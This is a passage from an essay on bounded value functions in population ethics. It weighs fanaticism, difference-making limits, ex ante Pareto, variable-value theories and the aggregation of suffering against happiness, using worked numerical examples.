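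In a variant by Wilkinson, the decision-maker is uncertain about life in the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about than Egypt. Suppose the safe option would be at least as good whatever research found, but the risky option is better while the facts are unknown. The decision-maker could then know what they would conclude after years of study and still be required to do the opposite now. Wilkinson shows that if fanaticism is false, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and ignores known backgrounds will face such a conflict.

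Bounded functions such as the ratio function avoid the conflict because they take known backgrounds into account. With such a function, different discoveries would support different choices. This is consistent, but it means accepting the original Egyptology objection. Russell points out that Wilkinson's principle about research can't be used to defend fanaticism, because combining it with stochastic dominance implies that fanaticism is false.

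A more direct reply is to apply the function only to our causal future, leaving out everything we cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea of making the world better from an impartial point of view. They also show that this approach can give people conflicting aims even when they accept the same theory and have the same information, because people at different times leave out different things.

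For example, suppose that one generation has created half of E, and the next must choose between another quarter of E for certain and a 59% chance of another half. If the ratio function covers both generations' achievements, the gamble is better. If the second generation counts only its own achievements, the sure option is better. The first generation would therefore want to commit the second to a gamble that the second would reject. The exponential function avoids this dispute because it gives the same ranking wherever the count starts.

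### Limits on the difference we make

A difference-making limit avoids the trouble with distant lives because it applies only to the difference we make. In Beckstead and Thomas's case, C makes a much greater difference than B, and with a much higher probability, so C is better. If K equals E, the limit is also low enough to affect our choices.

But a difference-making limit can favour an option that is worse for the world. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues show this with a coin toss in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022). The version below gives total amounts of good in tenths of E, with K equal to E.

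| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Option 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Option 2 | 4 | 10 |

Option 1 gives the world an even chance of 4 or 8, and option 2 an even chance of 4 or 10. Option 2 stochastically dominates option 1, so anyone who only wants the world to contain more good should choose it. But option 1 makes a difference of 4 in either case, while option 2 makes a difference of 0 or 10. On the ratio function, a certain difference of 4 is worth 2.86 and an even chance of 10 is worth 2.5. The difference-making limit therefore favours option 1, and the exponential function gives the same ranking.

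Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences cannot come from pure benevolence. They suggest that people who have them may partly want their own lives to be meaningful. That wish is understandable, but it is a poor basis for a theory of which outcomes are better.

The coin in this example determines both the background and what we achieve, but *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) gives a reason to think the problem is more common. It shows that when someone is uncertain enough about the background, stochastic dominance alone supports many of the gambles that expected value recommends. If we are that uncertain about how good or bad distant civilisations are, a difference-making limit will violate stochastic dominance in many large gambles where our success is independent of theirs.

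A limit on the difference we make also needs a baseline. Greaves and colleagues measure an action's difference against what would happen if the agent did nothing, and they assume only for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" has a clear enough meaning. Its meaning is especially unclear for a whole civilisation, where it could be extinction, staying on Earth, or whatever would happen without a deliberate plan.

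This choice can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose one option gives half of E for certain, and the other is a gamble with a 60% chance of all of E and a 40% chance of extinction. If value is measured from extinction, the sure option is better on the ratio function, because the gamble would need a 66.7% chance of success to match it. If value is instead measured from a default outcome of half of E, the sure option makes no difference, while the gamble has a 60% chance of gaining half of E and a 40% chance of losing it. The gamble is then better if losses count as much as gains of the same size. Greaves and colleagues report that comparing each pair of options directly, without a baseline, leads to cycles, so it does not solve the problem.

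The result also depends on who counts as "we". Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors who each prefer a safe project to a risky one, even though exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. Applied to a calibrated function, the donors could be two groups of settlers. Each group can create 0.17 E for certain or take an even chance of 0.4 E, and exactly one of the two gambles will pay off. If each group has its own ratio function with K equal to E, both choose the safe option and together create 0.34 E. If both had gambled, they would have been certain to create 0.4 E together. The difference of 0.06 E is more than a billion galaxies' worth of good.

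Applying one function to the two groups' combined total would prevent this loss. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should then include only two agents rather than everyone, and they suspect that this reasoning leads back to ordinary benevolence. If K is as large as E, the problem is negligible for individuals, because the function is almost perfectly linear over anything one person can do. It becomes serious only for agents who control a large share of the reachable universe.

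### A limit on the good within reach

If K equals E, the limit has to apply to the good within our reach, which is what E measures, and not to the total in the whole universe. A whole-universe limit of that size can make our choices depend on whether distant civilisations exist, and if it is a hard cut-off, it can make everything we do worthless. Raising K to the scale of the whole universe would remove these effects, but the function would then be nearly linear over everything we could do, and K would no longer be based on E.

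So the limit must apply to the difference we make. One version would count only the good that Earth's civilisation itself creates, but this would reward it for doing good that others would have done anyway. Greaves and colleagues describe someone who jumps into a pond to save a child before a better-placed rescuer can, because she wants to be the one who does it. Similarly, a civilisation could raise its own total by seizing galaxies that others would have used equally well.

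It is better to count all the good in the affectable universe, whoever creates it, and to measure the difference from an empty region. Taking a galaxy from someone who would have used it equally well then adds nothing, and the baseline no longer depends on what "doing nothing" means. Every person and generation from Earth can share one function if they fix the region's boundary at a single date and don't restart the count. Other civilisations inside the region still add to the background good, but the region's resources can support only about E in total. If K equals E, the next unit of good is still worth 25% of its initial value on the ratio function and 37% on the exponential, even when the region is full.

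Russell describes a value function with the required structure, which applies one bounded function to what happens nearby and another to what happens far away, then adds the results. The distant part contributes the same amount to every option, even when its size is correlated with our own success, so B no longer beats C. The function satisfies separability and stochastic dominance because it changes which outcomes count as equally good. In the coin example, suppose the 4 units that exist on heads are far away. Eight units split evenly between here and there are then better than eight units in one place, so option 2 no longer dominates option 1.

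This view violates Compensation, because moving happy people from one side of the boundary to the other can change the value of the world even if their lives stay the same. The boundary is also centred on us. A civilisation 20 billion light years away would have its own affectable universe, overlapping with ours, and would count the people in the overlap towards a different total. So two impartial civilisations could agree about every fact and every life's wellbeing and still disagree about which gamble is better.

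## What the limit does to the value of additional lives

When outcomes are certain, a calibrated function ranks them exactly as the total view does, because it always assigns a larger number to a larger total of wellbeing. The phrase "further lives count for less" can wrongly suggest that the two theories disagree about which populations are better. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, explains that someone who caps the value of total wellbeing differs from an ordinary utilitarian mainly in the risks they will take.

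### The Repugnant Conclusion remains

The best-known objection to the total view, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, therefore applies to the calibrated function too. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) describe it roughly as the claim that however many very well-off people a population contains, some other population is better even though all its members have lives barely worth living.

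Suppose a happy life has wellbeing 1 and a life barely worth living has 0.01. Ten billion happy lives then contain as much wellbeing as a trillion barely good ones. Adding one more barely good life makes the larger population better than the smaller one, on both the total view and a calibrated function. *Revisiting variable value population principles* objects that this lets mass poverty substitute for quality of life.

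A civilisation deciding how to use E could face the question in practice. If the energy for one happy life could instead support 200 barely good ones, the calibrated function ranks the 200 above the one. (MacAskill's Saturation View has a different answer, because it limits each kind of experience separately.)

The limit restricts which gambles are worth taking for such a population, as it does for any prize. If K equals E, the ratio function ranks filling E with happy lives for certain above a 50% chance of any number of barely good lives and nothing otherwise. The limit hardly restricts such gambles when the certain alternative is a much smaller happy population. With K at 10^35 lives, a one in 10^24 chance of enough barely good lives is better than ten billion happy lives for certain.

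The hard cut-off is a partial exception because value stops rising at K. Once a happy population contains K units of wellbeing, no other population counts as better. But a population of barely good lives with the same total counts as equally good, which is hardly more attractive than counting it as better.

### A coin toss that is better for everyone

The limit's main drawback in population ethics is that bounded functions of total wellbeing can violate ex ante Pareto when many people face the same gamble, as *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows. Under this principle, one prospect is better overall than another if, before anyone knows how the gamble turns out, it is at least as good for every person and better for some.

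Suppose N people exist whatever we do. With the sure option, each has a wellbeing of 1. With the gamble, a single coin toss gives each of them 2.2 on heads and 0 on tails. Everyone's expected wellbeing is 1.1 with the coin, so if expected wellbeing measures how good a prospect is for a person, the coin is better for all of them. On the ratio function:

1. The sure option has a value of N/(1 + N/K).
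2. The coin has an expected value of half of 2.2N/(1 + 2.2N/K), which is 1.1N/(1 + 2.2N/K).
3. The sure option is better when 1 + 2.2N/K is greater than 1.1 × (1 + N/K), which is when N is greater than K/11.

| Number of people | Value of the sure option | Expected value of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| K/100 | 0.0099 K | 0.0108 K |
| K/11 | 0.083 K | 0.083 K |
| K/2 | 0.333 K | 0.262 K |
| K | 0.5 K | 0.344 K |

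With K people, the option that is worse for every one of them has a value almost 50% higher than the other option. Changing the shape of the value function only changes the population at which this starts. The sure option begins to have the higher value at about K/6 people on the exponential function, 0.48 K on the adjustable function with k = 10, and K/2 on the hard cut-off.

Kosonen has a general argument that applies however cautious people are, so it holds even if people are reasonably cautious with their own lives and the coin may not be better for each of them. It compares giving one person, Alice, a fair coin toss that raises or lowers her wellbeing by a fixed amount with leaving her alone. If other people's wellbeing changes while Alice's situation stays the same, the toss should remain as good or as bad for her as before.

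Suppose the coin is at least as good for Alice as being left alone. If the value function ranked the two options this way at every total, each equal step up in total wellbeing would add at least as much value as the step before, and value would rise without limit. A bounded function must therefore rank leaving her alone higher at some total. If leaving her alone is at least as good for her, the same argument applies in reverse to totals below zero, provided that badness also has a limit.

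This matters to utilitarians because many of them rely on ex ante Pareto to defend adding up wellbeing. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a fixed group of people and assumed that what is better for each person, and what is better overall, both satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. He proved that if ex ante Pareto also holds, overall value must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. A bending function of the sum is not a weighted sum, so anyone who adopts a bending function gives up this argument for the total view. Weakening the axioms for overall value may not help much. Cibinel notes that, given some weak assumptions, ex ante Pareto and a simple dominance principle already require ranking policies by a sum of individual utilities.

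Defenders of an unlimited total view cannot use Harsanyi's theorem in its standard form either. The theorem assumes continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is worse than B. Kosonen points out that a St Petersburg gamble with unlimited numbers of happy lives violates this axiom, since even a tiny chance of playing it would have infinite expected value. So if there is no limit to how many people might exist, one must give up either continuity or ex ante Pareto. Kosonen finds that ignoring tiny probabilities, the main alternative to bounding value, also violates ex ante Pareto.

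### Whether the conflict arises only at cosmic scale

The obvious defence is that a population of K/11 is enormous. If K is 10^35, it is about 10^24 times the number of people now alive. Ex ante Pareto for a fixed population does not apply to many of the gambles that a calibrated function is meant to settle, such as whether to risk extinction for a chance of filling E, because they change who will exist.

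For smaller groups, the conflict arises only when the coin toss is very slightly better for people than the sure option. If the toss raises everyone's expectation by a fraction d, the sure option is better on the ratio function when N is above K × d/(1 + d). With eight billion people and K at 10^35, the conflict arises only if d is less than one part in 10^25, an advantage too small for anyone to detect.

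*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) supports this defence with a theorem. A rule that comes within some margin of satisfying the Pareto conditions differs from a weighted sum of individual utilities by at most half that margin. Conversely, nearly utilitarian rules violate the conditions only slightly. For ten billion people with wellbeing between 0 and 1, the ratio function stays within about 10^−16 units of a straight line.

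But this assumes that the rest of the affectable universe contains the same amount of good however the gamble turns out. Kosonen describes a case in which only Alice's wellbeing is at stake, but many other people flourish if she wins and have neutral lives if she loses. Her gain then falls on the nearly flat part of the function, and her loss on the steep part.

A medical choice could have this structure. Suppose Alice can either take a drug that gives her 1 unit of wellbeing for certain or have a digital implant that replaces damaged brain tissue. There is a 50% chance that digital systems can have experiences. If they can, the implant gives her 2.2 units, and if not, it gives her nothing. Her expected wellbeing with the implant is 1.1 units, and her choice affects nobody else.

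If digital systems can have experiences, a civilisation could also support far more good. Let K be 10^58 lives, and suppose the civilisation will create 10^58 lives if digital minds can be happy and 10^35 if they cannot. If they can, the universe will contain K units, so the 1.2 units that Alice might gain are worth only 0.3 on the ratio function. If they cannot, the 1 unit she might lose is worth almost exactly 1. The drug is therefore better overall, even though the implant is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else. If the civilisation might die out early, the drug still ranks higher when the civilisation's chance of filling the universe is above about 22%.

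Setting K too low makes the conflict far worse. With K at 10^35, Alice's possible gain would have to be more than 10^45 times her possible loss for the implant to be better. The cosmic-scale defence therefore fails, because a violation can involve a single patient if her prospects are correlated with the size of the future. With the ratio function, setting K at least as high as the largest possible future keeps the distortion within a factor of four. That is easier to accept, but it would still reverse some ordinary medical decisions.

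Another defence is to question the principle. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe them. Suppose one of two sisters carries a gene, nobody knows which, and a treatment gives the carrier 2.2 units and her sister 0. If we refer to the sisters by name, each has an expectation of 1.1 units. But "the sister without the gene" is certain to get 0. Whether the treatment is better for everyone than a guaranteed 1 unit each therefore depends on how we describe the sisters. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that almost all policy choices allow rival descriptions like these.

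This does not help with the coin that gives all N people the same result. Everyone gets 2.2 on heads and 0 on tails, so each person's expectation is 1.1 however they are described.

Calibrated functions violate ex ante Pareto. Theories that give extra weight to the worse off often do too, even when only one person exists, but their defenders can say that the theories protect someone who might end up badly off. A calibrated function gives the badly off no extra weight, so it can't be defended this way. It would still rank the sure option higher if everyone's wellbeing were far above 2.2 however the coin landed, provided the total were close enough to the limit.

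### Theories in which numbers count for less

In another family of theories, the value of additional lives diminishes as the number of lives grows, rather than as total wellbeing grows. Hurka (1983) proposed principles on which an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many, in *Value and population size*. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later examined similar views. These variable-value theories usually value a population at average wellbeing × f(n), where f rises towards a limit as the number of people, n, grows.

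| | Calibrated function of the total | Average wellbeing × f(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Implies the Repugnant Conclusion | Yes, unless the cut-off is hard | No |
| Can rank a world lower because it has an extra good life | No | Yes |
| Can rank a coin toss lower although it is better for everyone in a fixed population | Yes | No |
| Has an upper limit on value | Yes | Only if average wellbeing has one |

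The second theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because f(n) has an upper limit. Suppose f(n) is n/(1 + n/C), where C plays the same role for numbers of people that K plays for wellbeing. A population with a wellbeing of 0.01 then has a value below 0.01C, however large it is. C people with happy lives have a value of 0.5C, so no number of these barely good lives is better. The theory also avoids the conflict over the coin toss, because f(n) is the same for both options when the population is fixed.

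In exchange, these theories change rankings that involve no risk. Suppose C people each have a wellbeing of 1, and we can add someone with a wellbeing of 0.4 without affecting anyone else. That person would have a life well worth living, but the fall in the average outweighs the increase in numbers, so the addition makes the world worse. With this f, this addition would improve the world only if the new person's wellbeing were above 0.5.

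*Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (Sider 1991) discusses an objection by James Hudson, who imagines creating a happy hermit who never meets anyone. On Hurka's theory, whether this improves the world can again depend on facts about the ancient Egyptians. Hudson thought all such compromise theories had this problem, but Sider found one in which adding a life worth living is always an improvement. His theory lists happy people from best off to worst off and divides each successive person's wellbeing by a higher power of a number r slightly above 1.

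Sider does not endorse the theory, because it favours inequality. If r is 2, for example, two people at 10 have a combined value of 15, while one at 16 and one at 0 have a value of 16. The second outcome ranks higher although its total wellbeing is lower and less equally distributed. The Egyptians' wellbeing also matters again if we create two hermits, because it affects how much each hermit counts relative to the other.

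Calibrating a variable-value theory to physics would remove most of its advantage. With C at 10^35, any happy population smaller than about 10^33 people is still worse than some larger population whose members have 1% as much wellbeing. The theory therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only for populations larger than any that people have had to consider.

Spears and Stefánsson reach a similar result without using physics. They suppose that the future population will be vast and that most people in it will live much better than we do. They assume that adding one happy present-day professor would still not make the world worse. A variable-value theory is consistent with this assumption only if its value function starts to level off at a very large population. In one version, the parameter corresponding to C must be at least 2.3 trillion people.

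They then ask how many people with 1% as much wellbeing would be better than ten billion very well-off people. The answer is just over 1 trillion on the total view, 1.30 trillion on the theory with the 2.3 trillion parameter, and 1.13 trillion on a theory that gives geometrically less weight to better-off people. Anyone who rejects the total view because of such trades should dislike the other two theories almost as much. Spears and Stefánsson suggest accepting the trades, though they acknowledge that one could instead limit how much a single person's wellbeing can contribute.

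### Beckstead's case against diminishing value

Beckstead asks whether a billion more good years for civilisation would matter less if it had already had very many. In a case called the Last Colony, humanity has lasted a billion years and the Sun is about to make Earth uninhabitable. One other planet could support the same number of people for another billion years. In the Very Last Colony, our descendants have already flourished across much of the galaxy for 100 trillion years, and one final planet would give civilisation the same extra billion years.

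The final planet doubles the length of history in the Last Colony but extends it by only one part in 100,000 in the Very Last Colony. Many people feel that the planet matters less in the Very Last Colony, and a bounded function can explain why. Beckstead suspects that they are mistakenly judging the planet by how much it adds in proportion to the history before it. Participants in one study similarly preferred saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 people to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000.

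Beckstead mainly objects that a cap gives too little weight to the end of civilisation. In a third case, the Even Greater Future, people who have flourished for 100 trillion years discover that it is physically possible to continue for another 10^80. If value has already reached its cap, those extra years add essentially nothing, which Beckstead finds very hard to believe.

This is decisive against a hard cut-off, but a gradual bend has less extreme implications. If K is the good in the first 100 trillion years, then under the ratio function the final planet in the Very Last Colony is worth a quarter of what it would be worth at the start of history. The extra 10^80 years would raise total value from K/2 to almost K, so they are worth almost as much as everything that came before. That still seems low for a period 10^66 times as long.

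A defender could raise the cap whenever more becomes possible, which Beckstead calls the appeal to potential. The value of an outcome would then depend on which other outcomes were available. A civilisation that lasted 100 trillion years, and could have lasted hardly any longer, would rank above one that lasted a billion years more but could have lasted 10^80 years. Beckstead replies that the second history may be more disappointing but is plainly better, because it contains an extra billion good years. A calibrated function with a fixed K ranks these histories correctly, because K does not depend on which options are available.

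Others might apply a cap only within each period, because doubling the number of people alive at once seems to many less important than keeping civilisation going for twice as long. To test this, Beckstead supposes that colonists spend a billion years in stasis on the way to a new planet and wake after everyone on Earth has died. It is hard to believe that the delay alone would make their colony much more valuable. Relativity is also a problem, since observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two distant civilisations exist at the same time. A function of the total avoids both problems because it ignores when and where people live.

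As the universe fills, such a function also reduces the value of helping people who already exist. This rarely changes which of them we should help, but Beckstead notes that it could change whether we have a duty to help at all. Many people think we may give some extra weight to our own interests. If those interests keep their full weight while the value of helping others falls, a person who once had a duty to help the poor may no longer have one.

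Beckstead concludes that value without diminishing returns has the fewest implausible results, and that limits matter in practice only if they take effect early. Setting K at E makes the limit take effect roughly as late as it can while still affecting choices about reachable outcomes. This weakens most of these objections, but it also weakens the limit's protection against long shots.

### The last billion galaxies

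Suppose K and E are both 20 billion galaxies, and a civilisation fills them a billion at a time with equally happy people. The table gives the value that the first and last billion add, where one unit is the value of a billion galaxies on the total view.

| Function | First billion | Last billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1 | 1 |
| Hard cut-off | 1 | 1 |
| Adjustable, k = 10 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Exponential | 0.98 | 0.38 |
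| Ratio | 0.95 | 0.26 |

No group of people counts for less than any other, even though adding the last billion galaxies increases total value by only about a quarter as much as adding the first billion. "First" and "last" describe only the order in which we add them. Once all 20 billion galaxies are full, losing any billion of them, including those settled first, lowers the total value by 0.26 units on the ratio function.

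Under this function, the value of the whole is greater than the sum of what each part adds to the rest. Twenty separate losses of 0.26 total about 5 units, but losing everything removes 10. This is normal in other fields. Temkin, whose work on caps Beckstead discusses, compares moral ideals to events in a gymnastics competition, where even a perfect routine on the beam earns a limited number of points. Yet Temkin rejects using such caps to limit the value of additional future generations. A gymnast can earn more points in other events, but if wellbeing is the only thing that matters, nothing else can add value.

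The bend makes it better to guarantee that half of E flourishes than to take a 50% chance on all of it, which may count in its favour. Suppose each half has a 50% chance of flourishing, and otherwise the same people will exist there with no wellbeing. On the ratio function, the expected value is 0.25 K if one coin decides for both halves, and 0.33 K if exactly one half is sure to flourish. Kosonen uses a two-person version of this case as an objection, because everyone has the same prospects either way. But many people would prefer the second arrangement, since it guarantees that a great civilisation will exist somewhere. They could defend the bend by saying that such a civilisation's existence matters in addition to how well each person's life goes. This defence isn't available to someone who thinks that only individual wellbeing matters.

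## Suffering, and whether badness has a limit

The calculations so far have mostly assigned the worst possible result a value of zero. But a civilisation that spread through the affectable universe could fill part of it with misery. A value function therefore needs a rule for combining good with bad, and a shape below zero as well as above it.

### Adding goods and bads together or apart

Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the bounded function to the difference. Separate aggregation applies the function to the goods and to the bads, then subtracts the second result from the first. If an outcome contains g units of good and b units of bad, where one unit of good exactly offsets one unit of bad on the total view, and both follow the same curve v, its value is v(g − b) under joint aggregation and v(g) − v(b) under separate aggregation.

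Forethought illustrates the difference with a choice between 10 units of good mixed with 1 of bad, and 5 units of good with no bad. Joint aggregation always ranks the mixed option higher, because a net 9 is more than 5. Separate aggregation can rank it lower if the limit is low, as happens with the ratio function.

| K | Mixed option, joint | Mixed option, separate | 5 units of pure good |
|---|---|---|---|
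| 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 3.21 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 8.92 | 8.90 | 4.98 |

When K is 1, going from 5 to 10 units of good adds only 0.08, while the single unit of bad subtracts 0.5. Under separate aggregation, the two options tie when K is 5. At any higher K, both methods favour the mixed option.

### One bad star in 10^22

Forethought objects to both methods, assuming a limit so low that Common-sense utopia, confined to one solar system, is at least halfway to it.

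Suppose a civilisation fills all 10^22 reachable stars, and one star system is as bad as Common-sense utopia is good. Under separate aggregation, the goods are almost at their upper limit, but that one system brings the bads halfway to their limit, so it destroys half of the achievable value.

Joint aggregation avoids this but has a tipping problem. If a future contains a million galaxies of suffering and exactly enough good elsewhere to offset it, the net total is zero, so this future is no better than extinction. Adding one Common-sense utopia around one star raises its value to at least half of the maximum, although almost nothing about the universe has changed.

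Both objections depend on the low limit. The table gives the share of E that would have to go to bad uses, with the rest going to good ones, before the future lost half of its best possible value. It uses the ratio function and assumes that a star used badly is as bad as a star used well is good.

| Rule | K is one star system | K equals E |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 25% | 25% |
| Separate aggregation | One star in 10^22 | 23% |
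| Joint aggregation | Just under 50% | 33% |

When K equals E, turning one good star system bad lowers the value of a full universe by about one part in 4 × 10^21. Adding one Common-sense utopia to a perfectly balanced universe raises its value by about two parts in 10^22 of the best possible value. Both problems almost vanish because the function is nearly linear over changes as small as one star system.

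That near-linearity also explains why the calibrated function gives so little protection against long shots. For example, it ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future above a guaranteed Common-sense utopia. An intermediate limit handles both examples better. With K at 10,000 star systems, the guaranteed utopia ranks higher, and under separate aggregation one bad star removes only about 0.01% of the achievable value. But 10,000 bad stars, or one in every 10^18, would still remove half of that value.

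A high bend does not reduce the weight given to suffering. Forethought notes that many people think the worst possible world would be much worse than the best would be good. If a badly used star were a thousand times as bad as a well-used one is good, and K were equal to E, then under separate aggregation half the value would be lost if one star in 3,000 were badly used. Under the total view, the figure would be one in 2,000. Nearly all of this sensitivity therefore comes from the weight given to suffering rather than from the limit.

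### Whose happiness reduces whose suffering

The two methods still disagree when K equals E, but only about outcomes that involve a large share of the reachable universe. Suppose a civilisation has filled 60% of E with happy lives and could settle the other 40%, where some of the new lives would be miserable. On the total view and under joint aggregation, settling is worthwhile if fewer than half of the new lives are miserable. Under separate aggregation on the ratio function, it is worthwhile only if fewer than about 27% are miserable, because the extra happiness falls on a flatter part of the curve while the misery falls on the steepest part.

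Caution about misery may seem to favour separate aggregation. Parfit (1984) also gives a more general argument against joint aggregation in *Reasons and Persons*, where he claims that other people's happiness cannot reduce the badness of suffering in a life not worth living. Joint aggregation violates this claim, since on the ratio function one more miserable life subtracts only a quarter as much in a universe already full of happy people as it would in an empty one.

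This makes no difference when outcomes are certain, because one more happy life also adds only a quarter as much, but it matters in gambles. Suppose the affectable universe is equally likely to end up almost full of happy people or empty, and an action would create three miserable lives in the first case and one happy life in the second. Under joint aggregation, the misery counts as about 0.75 and the happiness as 1, so the action is an improvement. Under separate aggregation, as on the total view, the action makes things worse.

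Aggregating goods and bads separately requires deciding what counts as a bad. If each moment of suffering counts, even a population in which every life is well worth living can come out worse than nothing. For example, if each life contains nine times as much happiness as suffering, and the ratio function gives diminishing value to additional happiness but not diminishing weight to additional suffering, the population becomes bad overall once its happiness exceeds 8K. Parfit addressed a similar problem by distinguishing suffering that the rest of a good life compensates from suffering in a life not worth living. Adding a person with a good life would then not make the outcome worse, even though the person sometimes suffers. On this approach, which counts whole lives, suffering within a good life is accounted for in the measure of that person's wellbeing.

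### The functions below zero

A formula that works well for good outcomes can fail badly for outcomes with net suffering. This table extends the four functions to such outcomes and adds a version of the ratio function that mirrors its upper half.

| Function | Net suffering of K | Net suffering of 10K |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, as written | No value (division by zero) | +1.1 K |
| Ratio, mirrored: x/(1 + \|x\|/K) | −0.5 K | −0.91 K |
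| Exponential | −1.7 K | −22,000 K |
| Hard cut-off | −K | −10 K |
| Adjustable, k = 10 | −0.93 K | Almost exactly −K |

Without the mirroring, the ratio formula is unusable because it gives a vast amount of misery a higher value than nothing at all. The hard cut-off is linear below zero, and the adjustable function is symmetric when k is even.

The exponential value function, K(1 − e^(−x/K)), falls without limit as net suffering grows. Each additional K of net suffering does about 2.7 times as much harm as the one before. At x = −10K the exponential term is e^10, or about 22,000, and at x = −100K it is about 3 × 10^43.

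How much this matters depends on how much suffering the reachable resources could support. If they could produce as much bad as good, the worst reachable outcome has a value of −1.7 K and the best has a value of 0.63 K. Extinction is then better than a gamble between the two if the chance of the worst is above 27%, compared with 50% on the total view. If the same resources could produce ten times as much bad as good, the threshold falls to about one in 35,000, compared with one in 11 on the total view.

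One could also mirror the exponential function, but it would then lose its main advantage, that a fixed background cannot change the ranking of options. The ranking would be independent of the background only while the total stays on one side of zero, or while every option contains only goods.

### Leaving badness without a limit

The simplest approach, which many people find natural, is to count suffering in full, however much there is. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit on value, because extra years of bad life do not seem to become less bad. Parfit considers the principle that suffering stops mattering beyond some total and judges it "much more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion".

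Parfit supports this with two imagined hells. In the first, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In the second, ten million people suffer the same agony for one day less. Judged only by the quality of each life, the first hell is worse, but the second contains nearly a million times as much suffering. A smoothly bending function of total suffering ranks the second hell as worse, so the example does not count against it. The hard form of the limit, on which more agony is eventually not bad at all, is much more difficult to defend.

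However, without a lower limit, the argument for fanaticism applies to bad outcomes. For any amount of suffering and any tiny probability, there is some larger amount so bad that accepting the first for certain is better than running that tiny risk of the second, even if the risky option otherwise leads to a utopia. In an extreme example from Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss plus a minuscule chance of some vast number of lives barely worse than nothing. The chance can be one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in digits.

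If value has an upper limit but no lower one, the possibility of disaster can also make extinction look attractive. Forethought's essay on the long-run future illustrates this with a scale on which extinction is 0, the best feasible future is 1 and the worst is −10,000. Extinction then has a higher expected value than a gamble between the best and worst futures if the chance of the worst is above about one in 10,000.

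Setting K at E makes this much milder. On the ratio function with linear bads, the best reachable outcome is worth half as much as on the total view, and the worst is unchanged. The risk at which extinction becomes preferable is therefore at least about half the total view's figure. With K at one solar system, filling all 10^22 stars with happiness has a value of 1, while filling them with misery has a value of −10^22, so a one in 10^22 risk of that misery is enough to make extinction preferable.

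Population size also causes problems, even without risk. Parfit supposes that the value of extra happy people has an upper limit within any period, that the badness of lives not worth living has no limit, and that one person in ten billion has such a life. These assumptions lead to what he calls the Absurd Conclusion, that a huge population is very bad if everyone lives in the same century but very good if the same lives are spread over many centuries.

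A function that ignores when people live avoids that contrast, but Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, point out that a similar problem remains. If good lives have diminishing value and bad lives do not, adding more groups with the same mix of lives can turn a very good population into a very bad one. For example, life on Earth could be good on the whole, while life on many planets just like it, taken together, would be bad.

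With a calibrated function, a growing population becomes bad overall only at sizes far out of reach. Suppose one life in ten billion is miserable, and as bad as an ordinary life is good. If K is ten billion lives, the ratio function makes the population bad overall once it passes about 10^20 lives, which a civilisation on many planets could easily exceed. If K is 10^35, the threshold is about 10^45 lives, ten billion times as many as the resources could support. A population that just fills E is bad overall only if more than 38% of its lives are miserable.

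Parfit concluded that the asymmetry was untenable and gave up the upper limit. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, he later held that lives worth living have non-diminishing value, with no upper limit on their combined goodness. Someone who keeps an upper limit on goodness must either accept the reversal at unreachable sizes or limit badness too.

Infinite expectations give a further reason for a lower limit. If dark energy fades and E has no limit, the possible amount of suffering may have no limit either. Any option with a high enough chance of ever larger disasters would then have an expected value of minus infinity, and expected value could not rank two such options. A reply to *Why I'm a fanatic* argues that the standard reasons for accepting the axioms of expected utility for gambles with finitely many outcomes apply equally to gambles with infinitely many, and that the extended axioms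 require a bounded function. This argument applies to bad outcomes as well as good ones.

### Cheap suffering

A lower limit solves these problems by making additional suffering count for less once there is enough of it. But then, for any quantity of suffering, however large, adding it together with one barely good life makes the world better if enough similar suffering already exists. Forethought calls this "cheap suffering" and considers difficulties of this kind the strongest argument against the Saturation View, which limits the value of each kind of experience separately.

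Under separate aggregation, the same thing happens with a limit on total suffering. Suppose K is 10^35 lives and a barely good life is worth 0.01. On the ratio function, total suffering would have to reach about 10^72 lives' worth before any further amount, however large, reduced value by less than creating the barely good life would add. The threshold would be about 85K on a mirrored exponential function and about 4,000K on the adjustable function with k = 10. With a hard cut-off, further suffering doesn't reduce value at all once the total reaches K.

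Under joint aggregation, when a world is close to the lower limit, a gamble with a 50% chance of adding any amount of suffering and a 50% chance of offsetting all existing suffering can be better than leaving the world as it is. On the mirrored ratio function, this begins when net suffering exceeds K. Beckstead and Thomas compare such attitudes to extreme risk-seeking about very bad outcomes. For example, someone might refuse to cut a possible disaster to a tenth of its size because doing so would very slightly raise its probability.

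Forethought replies that every theory with a lower limit has such results if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to contain enormous suffering already. You can do nothing, or choose an option that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is not. If the existing suffering is close enough to the lower limit, the option has higher expected value than doing nothing. One must accept this result, accept fanaticism about bad outcomes, or stop maximising expected value.

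A very distant lower limit makes such cases rare, as Forethought suggests. If a barely good life is again worth 0.01, it outweighs the trillion suffering lives only when existing suffering passes about ten million K on the ratio function, 32K on the mirrored exponential and 19K on the adjustable function. If K equals E and reachable resources can support no more than E of suffering, no such case can arise within the affectable universe. Good and bad beyond it do not count, because the limit applies only to what is within reach.

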